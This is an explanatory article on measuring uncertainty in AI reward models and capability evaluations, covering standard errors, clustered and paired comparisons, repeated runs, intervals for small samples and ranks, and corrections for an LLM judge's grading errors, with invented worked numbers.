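# Estimating uncertainty in reward models and AI capability measurements from mixed evaluations

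## What is being estimated and where the error comes from

Developers, researchers and government institutes measure AI systems with evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. One evaluation is rarely conclusive, so a developer checking whether a new model improves on an old one may have a multiple-choice quiz, a set of programming problems and a few dozen long tasks that require software tools, each with its own scoring and number of items. Developers also rely on reward models, which are AI models that score the answers of other models, mostly during training. All of these measurements contain error. The size of the error in a figure that combines several of them depends on what the analyst wants to know and which parts of the measurement could have come out differently.

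### Reward models and preferences

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers need this number because many of the qualities they want, such as politeness or harmlessness, cannot be checked against an answer key. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, two language models are asked who the South African president is. One names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that this may have changed. The rater prefers the second answer, and that preference becomes one training example.

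To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 0.8 higher than B, then e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and the probability that A is chosen is 1/1.45, or 0.69. Even if both scores were exactly right, B would still be chosen about 31 times in 100.

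Developers usually start training from an existing language model. They replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, then adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. When A scores 0.8 higher than B, the penalty is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B.

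The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A reward of 3.1 therefore carries no information by itself, and the scores of two separately trained reward models have no common zero. Analysts can still check how a reward model orders answers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, reports the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater preferred. It calls this share the "win rate", which can be confusing because the term elsewhere means the share of head-to-head comparisons that a language model wins against a rival.

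### Capability scores and gains

A capability score summarises how well a system does on an evaluation, usually as an average over the items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that these scores are meaningful only in comparison, such as when a model beats or ties with another model, or outperforms a person. The quantity to estimate is therefore a capability gain, which is the difference in measured ability between two models, or between people or systems with and without AI help.

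Evaluations differ in scale. Many report accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. Others give partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in business software, awards points for the parts of a task that an agent completes. A win rate depends on the rival as much as on the model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in minutes or hours of skilled human work, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Accuracy points can't be added to hours, and even on one scale, equal increases may not be equal improvements. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy eliminates four fifths of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 54% eliminates less than a tenth.

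Evaluation procedures differ too, and changing the procedure can move a score more than changing the model does. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software, tools and prompts through which a model runs on an evaluation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 on 500 software-repair tasks through two harnesses. It solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other. The score also depends on how many attempts a model gets and how they are counted. Another model in the study, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks when given one try, 52.9% in at least one of five tries, and 15.5% in all five. Where no answer key exists, evaluators also have to choose a judge, which is a person or language model that grades the answers.

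Evaluations also differ in size. In the data that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses, the nine evaluations on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, have between 33 and 307 tasks. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions according to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Long tasks cost more to write and run, so the evaluations that most resemble real work tend to be small.

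### The estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that an estimate is supposed to capture. For a suite of 40 tasks, one estimand is a model's accuracy on those 40 tasks, and another is its accuracy on tasks of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The plain average of the task scores estimates both, but with different error bars. The error bars for benchmark accuracy reflect only how the model's behaviour varies between runs. Those for generalized accuracy must also reflect the choice of tasks, because a different sample of 40 would have given a different average even if the model behaved identically every time.

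Miller writes this as a sum. With n independently drawn tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average is

(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

where V_items measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and V_runs is the average variance of the outcome on a single task. For accuracy on these particular tasks, V_items drops out.

Suppose a model always solves 10 of the 40 tasks, never solves another 10, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. Its average is 50%, and V_items and V_runs are both 0.125. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated measurements with fresh samples. Whether those samples include new tasks or only new runs depends on the estimand.

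| Runs per task | Standard error for these 40 tasks | Standard error for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 1.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.6 points |

A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With ten runs per task, the same data give an interval of about 46.5% to 53.5% for these tasks and about 38.5% to 61.5% for tasks of this kind in general.

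NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, reports the same result for real models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals for benchmark accuracy are wider than necessary. Two models can differ significantly on the questions in the set without differing significantly on questions of that kind in general.

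Which error bar to report depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, would reserve the narrower one for cases where the particular questions are the goal, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of famous open problems. That seems right for claims about capability, but evaluators seldom draw their questions at random from any population, and Miller describes the population as hypothetical and unseen. The wider error bar covers new questions written in the same way, but no standard error measures how closely those questions resemble the work that people will give the model.

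An estimand must also specify what is being tested. Hardy and colleagues computed the reliability of agent rankings, meaning the share of variation in measured standing that reflects real differences. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models, averaged over harnesses. A buyer who will deploy a particular pair can therefore trust a ranking that is too unreliable for a researcher comparing the models themselves.

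A confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, say 95%. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually captures it, which can differ from the stated share. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given a statistical model, the data and a prior, which is a distribution that expresses what the analyst assumed before seeing the data. Checking coverage requires knowing the true value, so researchers use simulated data. *Position* (2025), a paper about error bars on small evaluations, compares confidence and credible intervals on data simulated with a known accuracy.

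### Where the error comes from

The choice of items produces error even when nothing else varies. In an example from Wang, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and neither ever changes an answer. One gets 50 right and the other 52. If a model has an even chance of getting any newly drawn question right, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two could easily come from which questions were drawn. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so using four times as many questions halves it.

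Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve setups ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the spread. The variation can be much larger on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench*, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on the same task two runs later. Averaging over more items, or over more runs of the same items, reduces the effect of this variation on the overall score.

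Adding more problems to an evaluation does not remove all of the error that graders introduce. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the statistical literature, lists language models used as judges among the causes of uncertain results. A judge's random mistakes average out over many answers, but a consistent bias does not. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in twenty and never rejects a right one, a model with a true accuracy of 40% will score about 43% on average, whether the evaluation has 200 problems or 20,000. The larger evaluation only narrows the interval around 43%.

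The same holds for procedure, and here Hardy and colleagues supply the algebra. For models that all run on n tasks through h harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking on one evaluation is

M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(n·h))

M is the variance of real differences between models, T reflects how much better or worse models do on particular tasks, H reflects the same for particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, n, grows, T/n and E/(n·h) shrink toward zero, but H/h doesn't change because h is the number of harnesses. With invented values of 1 for M and T, 0.5 for H and 3.3 for E, a test with 50 tasks and two harnesses has a reliability of 0.77. Increasing the number of tasks to 5,000 raises reliability to 0.80, while keeping 50 tasks and using four harnesses raises it to 0.86.

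In their real data, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.097 to the reliability of model rankings. That figure comes from leaderboards with very few harnesses (two or three per evaluation on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard), so the estimate of H is rough. The formula implies a ceiling regardless of that estimate.

Preference data for reward models is scarce. Developers typically have hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than language models train on. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same data, and the models gave widely varying scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which answers it prefers, but the researchers also report substantial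 disagreement between such models more generally. Testing a reward model on more items would measure its faults more precisely, but reducing them takes more or better comparisons.

Even then some uncertainty would remain, which statisticians separate by cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the outcome itself, such as disagreement among raters, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Suppose the true score gap between two answers is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer is then 0.60 or 0.77. The variance of a single choice splits into an epistemic part of 0.007, from not knowing which gap is right, and an aleatoric part of 0.209, from disagreement among raters. The epistemic part hardly affects predictions of one rater's choice, but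 it matters a good deal to a developer who trains a language model towards whatever scores highest, because it is uncertainty about the scores themselves.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* follows the common assumption that each answer has one fixed reward and that all the aleatoric variation lies in the choice between answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead collects several ratings of the same action and treats their spread as aleatoric uncertainty. It treats disagreement among several trained estimates (an ensemble) as epistemic uncertainty.

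That dependence is an example of the last source of error, the analyst's own assumptions. The usual standard error treats questions as independent. DROP asks many questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this grouping in real results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Adding more questions about the same passages would have done little to reduce it. The usual interval also assumes that averages follow a bell curve. This holds well for thousands of items, but on small, specialised evaluations, according to *Position*, such intervals usually understate the uncertainty dramatically. If a model solves ten tasks out of ten, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives a 95% credible interval from 72% to 99.8%. Adding items makes the bell curve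 a better approximation, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about how the items are related.

### A running example

The following comparison and its numbers are invented. A developer has run an old and a new model on three evaluations and wants a single figure, with an error bar, for how much better the new one is.

| Evaluation | Items | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 1,000 questions | 70% | 74% |
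| Coding set | 200 problems | 40% | 60% |
| Agent suite | 40 tasks | 30% | 45% |

All the scores are percentages, but they are less alike than they look, because a model can earn points on a quiz by guessing but can't complete a long task with software tools that way.

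## Error bars for a single evaluation

The quiz result may be uncertain even though its 1,000 questions make it look like the most dependable of the three evaluations in the running example. The new model scored 74% on the quiz and the old one 70%. The standard error of that four-point gain can be anything from 1.2 to 3.0 points, depending on how the questions relate to each other and whether the analyst compares the models question by question. The gain is clear if the standard error is 1.2 points but could easily be chance if it is 3.0.

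The methods for calculating these error bars are old. Miller collected them for language models in 2024, drawing on experiment design and the social sciences. Later authors have mostly measured how much Miller's advice matters or shown where it fails.

### The standard error of a mean score

Write s_i for the score on question i and s̄ for the average over n questions. The usual formula for the standard error is then

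SE = √( Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n − 1) ) / √n

If every score is either 0 or 1, this is almost exactly

SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n )

The new model's standard error on the quiz is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) = 0.0139, or 1.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from 71.3% to 76.7%. The calculation treats the 1,000 questions as a sample, so the interval is for the model's accuracy on questions of this kind in general.

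The shorter formula works only for right-or-wrong scoring. Suppose an agent earns 0.4 on half of its tasks and 0.6 on the other half. The standard deviation of its scores is 0.1, but the shorter formula would use 0.5 and make the error bar five times too wide. Miller found that the technical report on the Llama 3 models mistakenly applied the shorter formula to fractional scores.

### Questions that come in groups

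Both formulas treat the questions as independent, but a model that misunderstands a passage in a reading test like DROP will probably get several questions wrong at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for this:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. When a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

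If every group has m questions and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the formula reduces to multiplying the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the quiz has 200 groups of five questions and ρ is 0.3. The multiplier is √2.2, or 1.48, so the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points and the interval widens to 70–78%. The 1,000 questions provide about as much information as 455 independent ones.

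A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. Miller measured a standard error of 1.62 points on it with clustering and 0.86 without, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The effect varies a lot between tests. Clustering more than tripled the standard error on DROP but added only about a tenth on RACE-H, although both ask several questions per passage. The correction is therefore hard to guess from a test's format, but evaluators can compute it from the existing scores and a record of which questions belong together.

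Deciding what counts as a group takes some judgement. Tasks may share a document, a code repository or a template, and the analyst should group by the largest source of shared difficulty. The formula also needs many groups. If all 40 tasks in an agent suite came from five office applications, there would be only five independent groups, and the clustered standard error would be very unreliable.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

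When two models have separate error bars and nothing else is known, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE_gain = √( SE_old² + SE_new² )

Applied to the running example, with all items treated as independent, this gives:

| Evaluation | Gain | Standard error, unpaired | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | 4 points | 2.0 points | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Coding set | 20 points | 4.9 points | 10.4 to 29.6 |
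| Agent suite | 15 points | 10.7 points | −6.0 to 36.0 |

The interval for the quiz gain barely excludes zero. If the grouping above applied to both models, the gain's standard error would be 3.0 and the interval would easily include zero.

But this calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves most of the gap intact. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question and then computes the standard error of those differences. On the quiz, each difference is +1 if only the new model was right, −1 if only the old one was, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the new model gained 90 questions and lost 50. The net gain is still 40 questions, or 4 points, and the standard error is

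√( ((90 + 50)/1,000 − 0.04²) / 1,000 ) = 0.0118

or 1.2 points. The interval now runs from 1.7 to 6.3. No one has run either model again. The narrower interval comes entirely from knowing that the models agreed on the other 860 questions.

The same result follows from the correlation between the two models' scores, which is 0.66 here. Miller suggests that developers publish that correlation with the paired standard errors. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so the correlation is usually positive and pairing nearly always helps. Grouping still matters after pairing, but the analyst should apply the clustered formula to the differences. If the differences within each group of five had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 1.2 to 1.4.

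Someone who has only the published averages can't do any of this. Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of the gap between two models of similar accuracy is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model. For the quiz, the rule gives 1.4, and the actual value is 1.2. All the data came from evaluations that score correctness, and Wang did not allow for grouped questions, so the rule is best used for a first reading of someone else's results.

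Analysts can also use these formulas before running anything. To detect a true gain of δ in 80% of attempts, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, an evaluation needs about

n = 7.85 × V_diff / δ²

independent questions, where V_diff is the variance of the paired differences. On the quiz V_diff is 0.138, so about 680 questions are enough to detect a gain of 4 points, but a gain of 2 points takes about 2,700. Miller works an example with a gain of 3 points, gets 969 questions, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. There appears to be a slip in the arithmetic: the example uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which would lower the answer to about 727. The general point survives. Forty tasks are too few to detect anything but a large gain.

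### What repeated runs buy

All of this takes one run of each model as given. If the models answer differently each time, the variance of a paired gain on n items has three parts:

( V_gap + V_old/K + V_new/K ) / n

V_gap measures how much the true gain differs from item to item. V_old and V_new are the average run-to-run variances of the two models on a single item, and K is the number of times each model is run on each item. Only the last two terms shrink as K grows.

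Take the agent suite, and suppose that the new model gained 10 tasks and lost 4. With one run per task the paired standard error is 9.0 points. Suppose further that V_gap is 0.0875 and that each model's run variance is 0.12. If the measured gain stayed at 15 points, more runs would have this effect:

| Runs of each model per task | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 points | −2.7 to 32.7 |
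| 5 | 5.8 points | 3.6 to 26.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 points | 5.2 to 24.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.7 points | 5.8 to 24.2 |

Five runs per task achieve most of the reduction in error that repeated runs can provide. Fifteen more hardly narrow the interval, because the choice of tasks now dominates the error. With 200 runs per model, running 200 different tasks once each would be better and would give a standard error of 4.0 points. But that would require writing 160 new tasks, and repeating existing ones is often cheaper.

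When Wang compared finished models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the standard error from runs, so averaging over runs is very effective. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired, single-run comparison. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

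When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score, which removes run-to-run variation.

Miller advises against another shortcut, lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With normal sampling, the variance of a single score is 1/12 from differences between questions plus 1/6 from differences between runs, or 1/4 in total. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so its chance of being correct on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found the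 same pattern on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning test, where lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 shifted variance from runs to questions and left the total unchanged.

A lower temperature can also change the score itself. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of software-repair tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Runs at temperature zero can still differ, and the difference can begin with a few words. In two such runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time). In one run, the model then planned to search for a piece of code, searched a single file, and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source, searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

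The same researchers calculated that, given the median spread between runs in their data, it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents that ran each pairing 52 times on one task, repeats those figures as planning guidance. The figures account only for variation between runs, so they apply to claims about those 500 tasks and not to software repair in general.

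Averaging each question's run-to-run variance over all the questions measures run-to-run variation better than comparing the overall scores of a few runs, because it uses far more of the data. In Wang's simulation, with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

### Small evaluations

The usual interval relies on a bell curve from the central limit theorem (CLT), which applies to averages over many independent items. Miller considers the interval adequate for evaluations with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how it performs with few questions.

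A simulation tested how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 sets in all. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was worse at smaller sizes. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the recorded scores, also fell short, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson's 1927 interval did well at all four sizes, as did a Bayesian credible interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

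The usual interval fails worst when the measured success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If a later model solved all 40 tasks in the agent suite, the interval would have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

Wilson's interval avoids the problem by using a different standard error. It contains every possible true accuracy θ for which the observed accuracy p lies within 1.96 of θ's own standard errors, √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Solving for θ gives, with z = 1.96,

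( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 40 successes in 40, the lower limit is 40/(40 + 1.96²), or 91.2%, and the upper limit is 100%. A true accuracy of 91.2% has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so a perfect score is 1.96 standard errors above it.

The Bayesian calculation updates a uniform prior with S successes in n attempts. The result is a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. For 40 successes in 40 attempts, the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 91.4% to 99.9%. This interval excludes 100%, the most probable value, because it cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. An interval made of the most probable values would run from 93.0% to 100%. Reporting an interval matters more than which one is reported, because all of them allow for a failure rate of several per cent.

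The methods give similar intervals when the score isn't close to 0% or 100%. For the new model's actual score of 45% on the 40 tasks, the usual interval is 29.6% to 60.4% and Wilson's is 30.7% to 60.2%.

The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian method because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which makes its average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with true accuracies that were mostly high or mostly low, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its good results don't depend on this match. It seems the safer default for a single accuracy on independent items.

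Harder cases have no equally simple formula. When the questions were few and grouped, only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage in the simulations; the usual and clustered intervals did not. When two models answered the same few questions, every non-Bayesian method tested had coverage well below the intended level. The paper supplies code for both cases. The agent suite can also be analyzed with the sign test, which uses only the 14 tasks on which the models differed. If each of those tasks were equally likely to favor either model, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. The bell-curve calculation from the paired standard error gives about 10%.

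Bowyer and colleagues decline to set a minimum number of questions for the usual interval to be safe, because it depends on the data, though their paper's title mentions "a few hundred". The quiz is well above that, the coding set is borderline, and the agent suite is far below.

### Bayesian estimates from repeated runs

An average score doesn't show how reliably a model solves each task. A score of 50% might mean that the model always solves half of the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. The difference matters to a company that plans to automate one of those tasks. Repeated runs can distinguish the two cases, but there are usually only a few per task, so the estimates are rough. If a model solves a task in four of five runs, a uniform prior gives a 95% credible interval of 36% to 96% for its success rate.

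*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) computes a distribution like this for every prompt and uses them all to calculate whatever summary the user needs, such as the mean, the success rate on the worst prompt, or the number of prompts on which the system succeeds at least 95% of the time. A model that has solved a task in five runs out of five has only a 26% probability of meeting that 95% threshold, and 20 out of 20 raises the probability to only 66%.

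Because the distributions update after every run, the evaluator can use them to choose which prompt to run next. Rerunning a prompt close to the threshold is more useful than rerunning one the model has already failed 15 times. With this approach, Kher and colleagues needed 43–44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks to estimate how many prompts were above a threshold. The method saved few runs on JailbreakBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly every prompt.

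Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use the same idea for averages and rankings. In the right-or-wrong case, a question that a model answers correctly in c of K runs has an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(K + 2), with variance

(c + 1)(K − c + 1) / ( (K + 2)²(K + 3) )

The benchmark estimate is the mean of these rates. Its standard error is the square root of the summed variances, divided by the number of questions. The method compares two models by dividing the gap between their estimates by √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A ratio of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the order is right. The method also handles graded answers, such as "correct", "partly correct" and "refused", by giving each grade a weight.

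Its uniform prior, applied independently to each of 40 tasks, amounts to a strong assumption that the average is near 50%, with a standard deviation of only 4.6 points. If a model solved all 40 tasks in all five runs, with 200 successes and no failures, the formula would put its accuracy at 86%, with an interval of roughly 82% to 90%. When all models have the same number of runs, the prior pulls every score towards 50% by the same proportion, so the ranking is the same as ranking by plain average. Hariri and colleagues prove this and give a conversion back to the ordinary scale. That conversion, or a hierarchical model that estimates from the data how much tasks differ, is better for estimating the level of accuracy.

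They also ranked eleven models on four mathematics competitions by the plain average and by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On HMMT'25, one of the four, the ranking by average settled after about 44 runs per question, while rankings by pass@k took about 70. The test was whether a ranking matched the ranking by average score over 80 runs, which gives the average an advantage. Still, the result is a good reason not to rank models by pass@k unless users will actually make several attempts.

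Both methods hold the set of questions fixed, so their intervals do not allow for new ones.

### Intervals for a rank

Leaderboards rank models by score, but the uncertainty in a rank depends on the gaps between scores as well as their error bars. A model's rank can be very uncertain even when its score is measured precisely, if five other models are within a point of it. A model with a poorly measured score may still be safely first if its lead is large enough.

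*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds rank intervals from paired tests. The method compares every pair of models in both directions and tightens the significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. In a field of 15, a model with three significantly better rivals and eight significantly worse ones has a rank interval of 4 to 7.

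They applied this to 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 different wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations of question and prompt as independent observations, the models separated almost perfectly. When they treated each subject's average as one observation, giving only 57, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were identical in both analyses, but the populations differed. The first analysis supports claims about this exact set of questions and prompts, and the second supports claims about new subjects.

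Using prompt wordings as the observations gave nearly the same clear ranking as the first analysis, even with only 57 of the 100 wordings. On this test, the choice of subjects mattered more than the wording of prompts, which the next section covers. Some subjects also separated the models better than others. Clinical knowledge divided them into several groups, while almost all of them tied on virology.

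With 570,000 observations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and testing whether one model beats another by more than that. Users also need to know whether an interval's 95% coverage applies to one model at a time or to the entire leaderboard at once, which requires wider intervals.

### Reading a published error bar

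Most readers meet these calculations as thin lines on a bar chart, often without a label. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI developers commonly draw one standard error on each side. Such a bar captures the true value about 68% of the time, while people tend to read it as near certainty. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. The difference is easy to see on the quiz:

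| What the bars show | Old model | New model | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard error each side | 68.6 to 71.4 | 72.6 to 75.4 | No |
| 95% confidence interval | 67.2 to 72.8 | 71.3 to 76.7 | Yes |

Both charts show the same data, but a reader would probably see a clear win for the new model in the first and a tie in the second. The difference is significant, since the paired interval for the gain, 1.7 to 6.3 points, excludes zero. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Arawjo notes that even for unpaired scores, two intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the claim is that one model beats another, the chart should show the gap with its own interval.

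Labels for error bars vary. Arawjo found that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, marks its bars as 95% intervals, while Scale AI, which runs several leaderboards, describes its bars only as a "range". Anthropic labelled one set of results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which does not specify whether the bars are standard errors or intervals. The phrase "within problems" suggests that the bars include variation between runs but not variation from the choice of problems. If so, doubling their length would not give an interval for performance on problems of that kind in general.

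Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the number of groups beside each score. If evaluators also reported the number of runs, and whether the error bar allows for new questions or only new runs, readers could work out which claims the result can support.

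## Correcting for how an evaluation was run and graded

A developer asks a language model to grade 1,000 answers, and this LLM judge passes 600 of them. The standard error of that 60% is 1.5 percentage points, but it doesn't include the judge's bias, which grading more answers would not remove. A harness that loses a model's notes or a faulty test also biases the result, and repeating the evaluation in the same way repeats the bias.

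The right correction depends on the kind of procedure. An analyst can estimate and remove a judge's bias by comparing its grades with human labels. Prompts have no single correct wording, so if several wordings are equally reasonable, the error bar should also include the variance between their results. Some procedures measure different things, and reporting their results separately is more useful than averaging them.

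### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Two numbers describe a judge that only passes or fails answers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it fails. Suppose people have labelled another 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and the judge passed 90 of the right ones and failed 80 of the wrong ones. Its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and its estimated specificity is 0.80.

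If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate p combines right answers that it passes and wrong answers that it fails to catch:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Here the correction gives 0.40/0.70, or 57.1%.

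The denominator, 0.70, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. The gap between two models in the judge's scores is the true gap multiplied by J. If this judge had graded the coding set in the running example, where the models scored 40% and 60%, the corrected scores would be 28.6% and 57.1%, and the gain would be 28.6 points instead of 20.

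The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own error. The delta method, a standard approximation, multiplies the variance of each one by the square of how fast θ changes with it. Those rates of change are 1/J for p, (1 − θ)/J for q₀ and −θ/J for q₁, so

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled. The three terms in the brackets come to 0.00024, 0.00029 and 0.00029. Their sum divided by 0.49 is 0.0017, and the standard error is 4.1 points. The 95% interval was 57.0% to 63.0% before the correction and is now 49.1% to 65.2%. Grading more answers would eliminate only the 0.00024, which would still leave a standard error of 3.5 points. The rest of the error comes from having so few human labels.

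In simulations with a slightly worse judge and the same numbers of answers and labels, Lee and colleagues found that intervals built this way contained the true rate about 95% of the time. They first add one success and one failure to each group of labels, which helps in small samples. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

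On real data, correcting for grading errors can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue, MovieLens, rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full set of items and used them to correct scores on easier subsets, where the judges made fewer mistakes. Thirty of the 35 corrected values were above 100%, and 28 of those had intervals entirely above 100%. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because the error rates were right for the full set but wrong for the subsets. Impossible values make this mismatch easy to notice, but on a model with middling scores it would produce a wrong number that looks believable.

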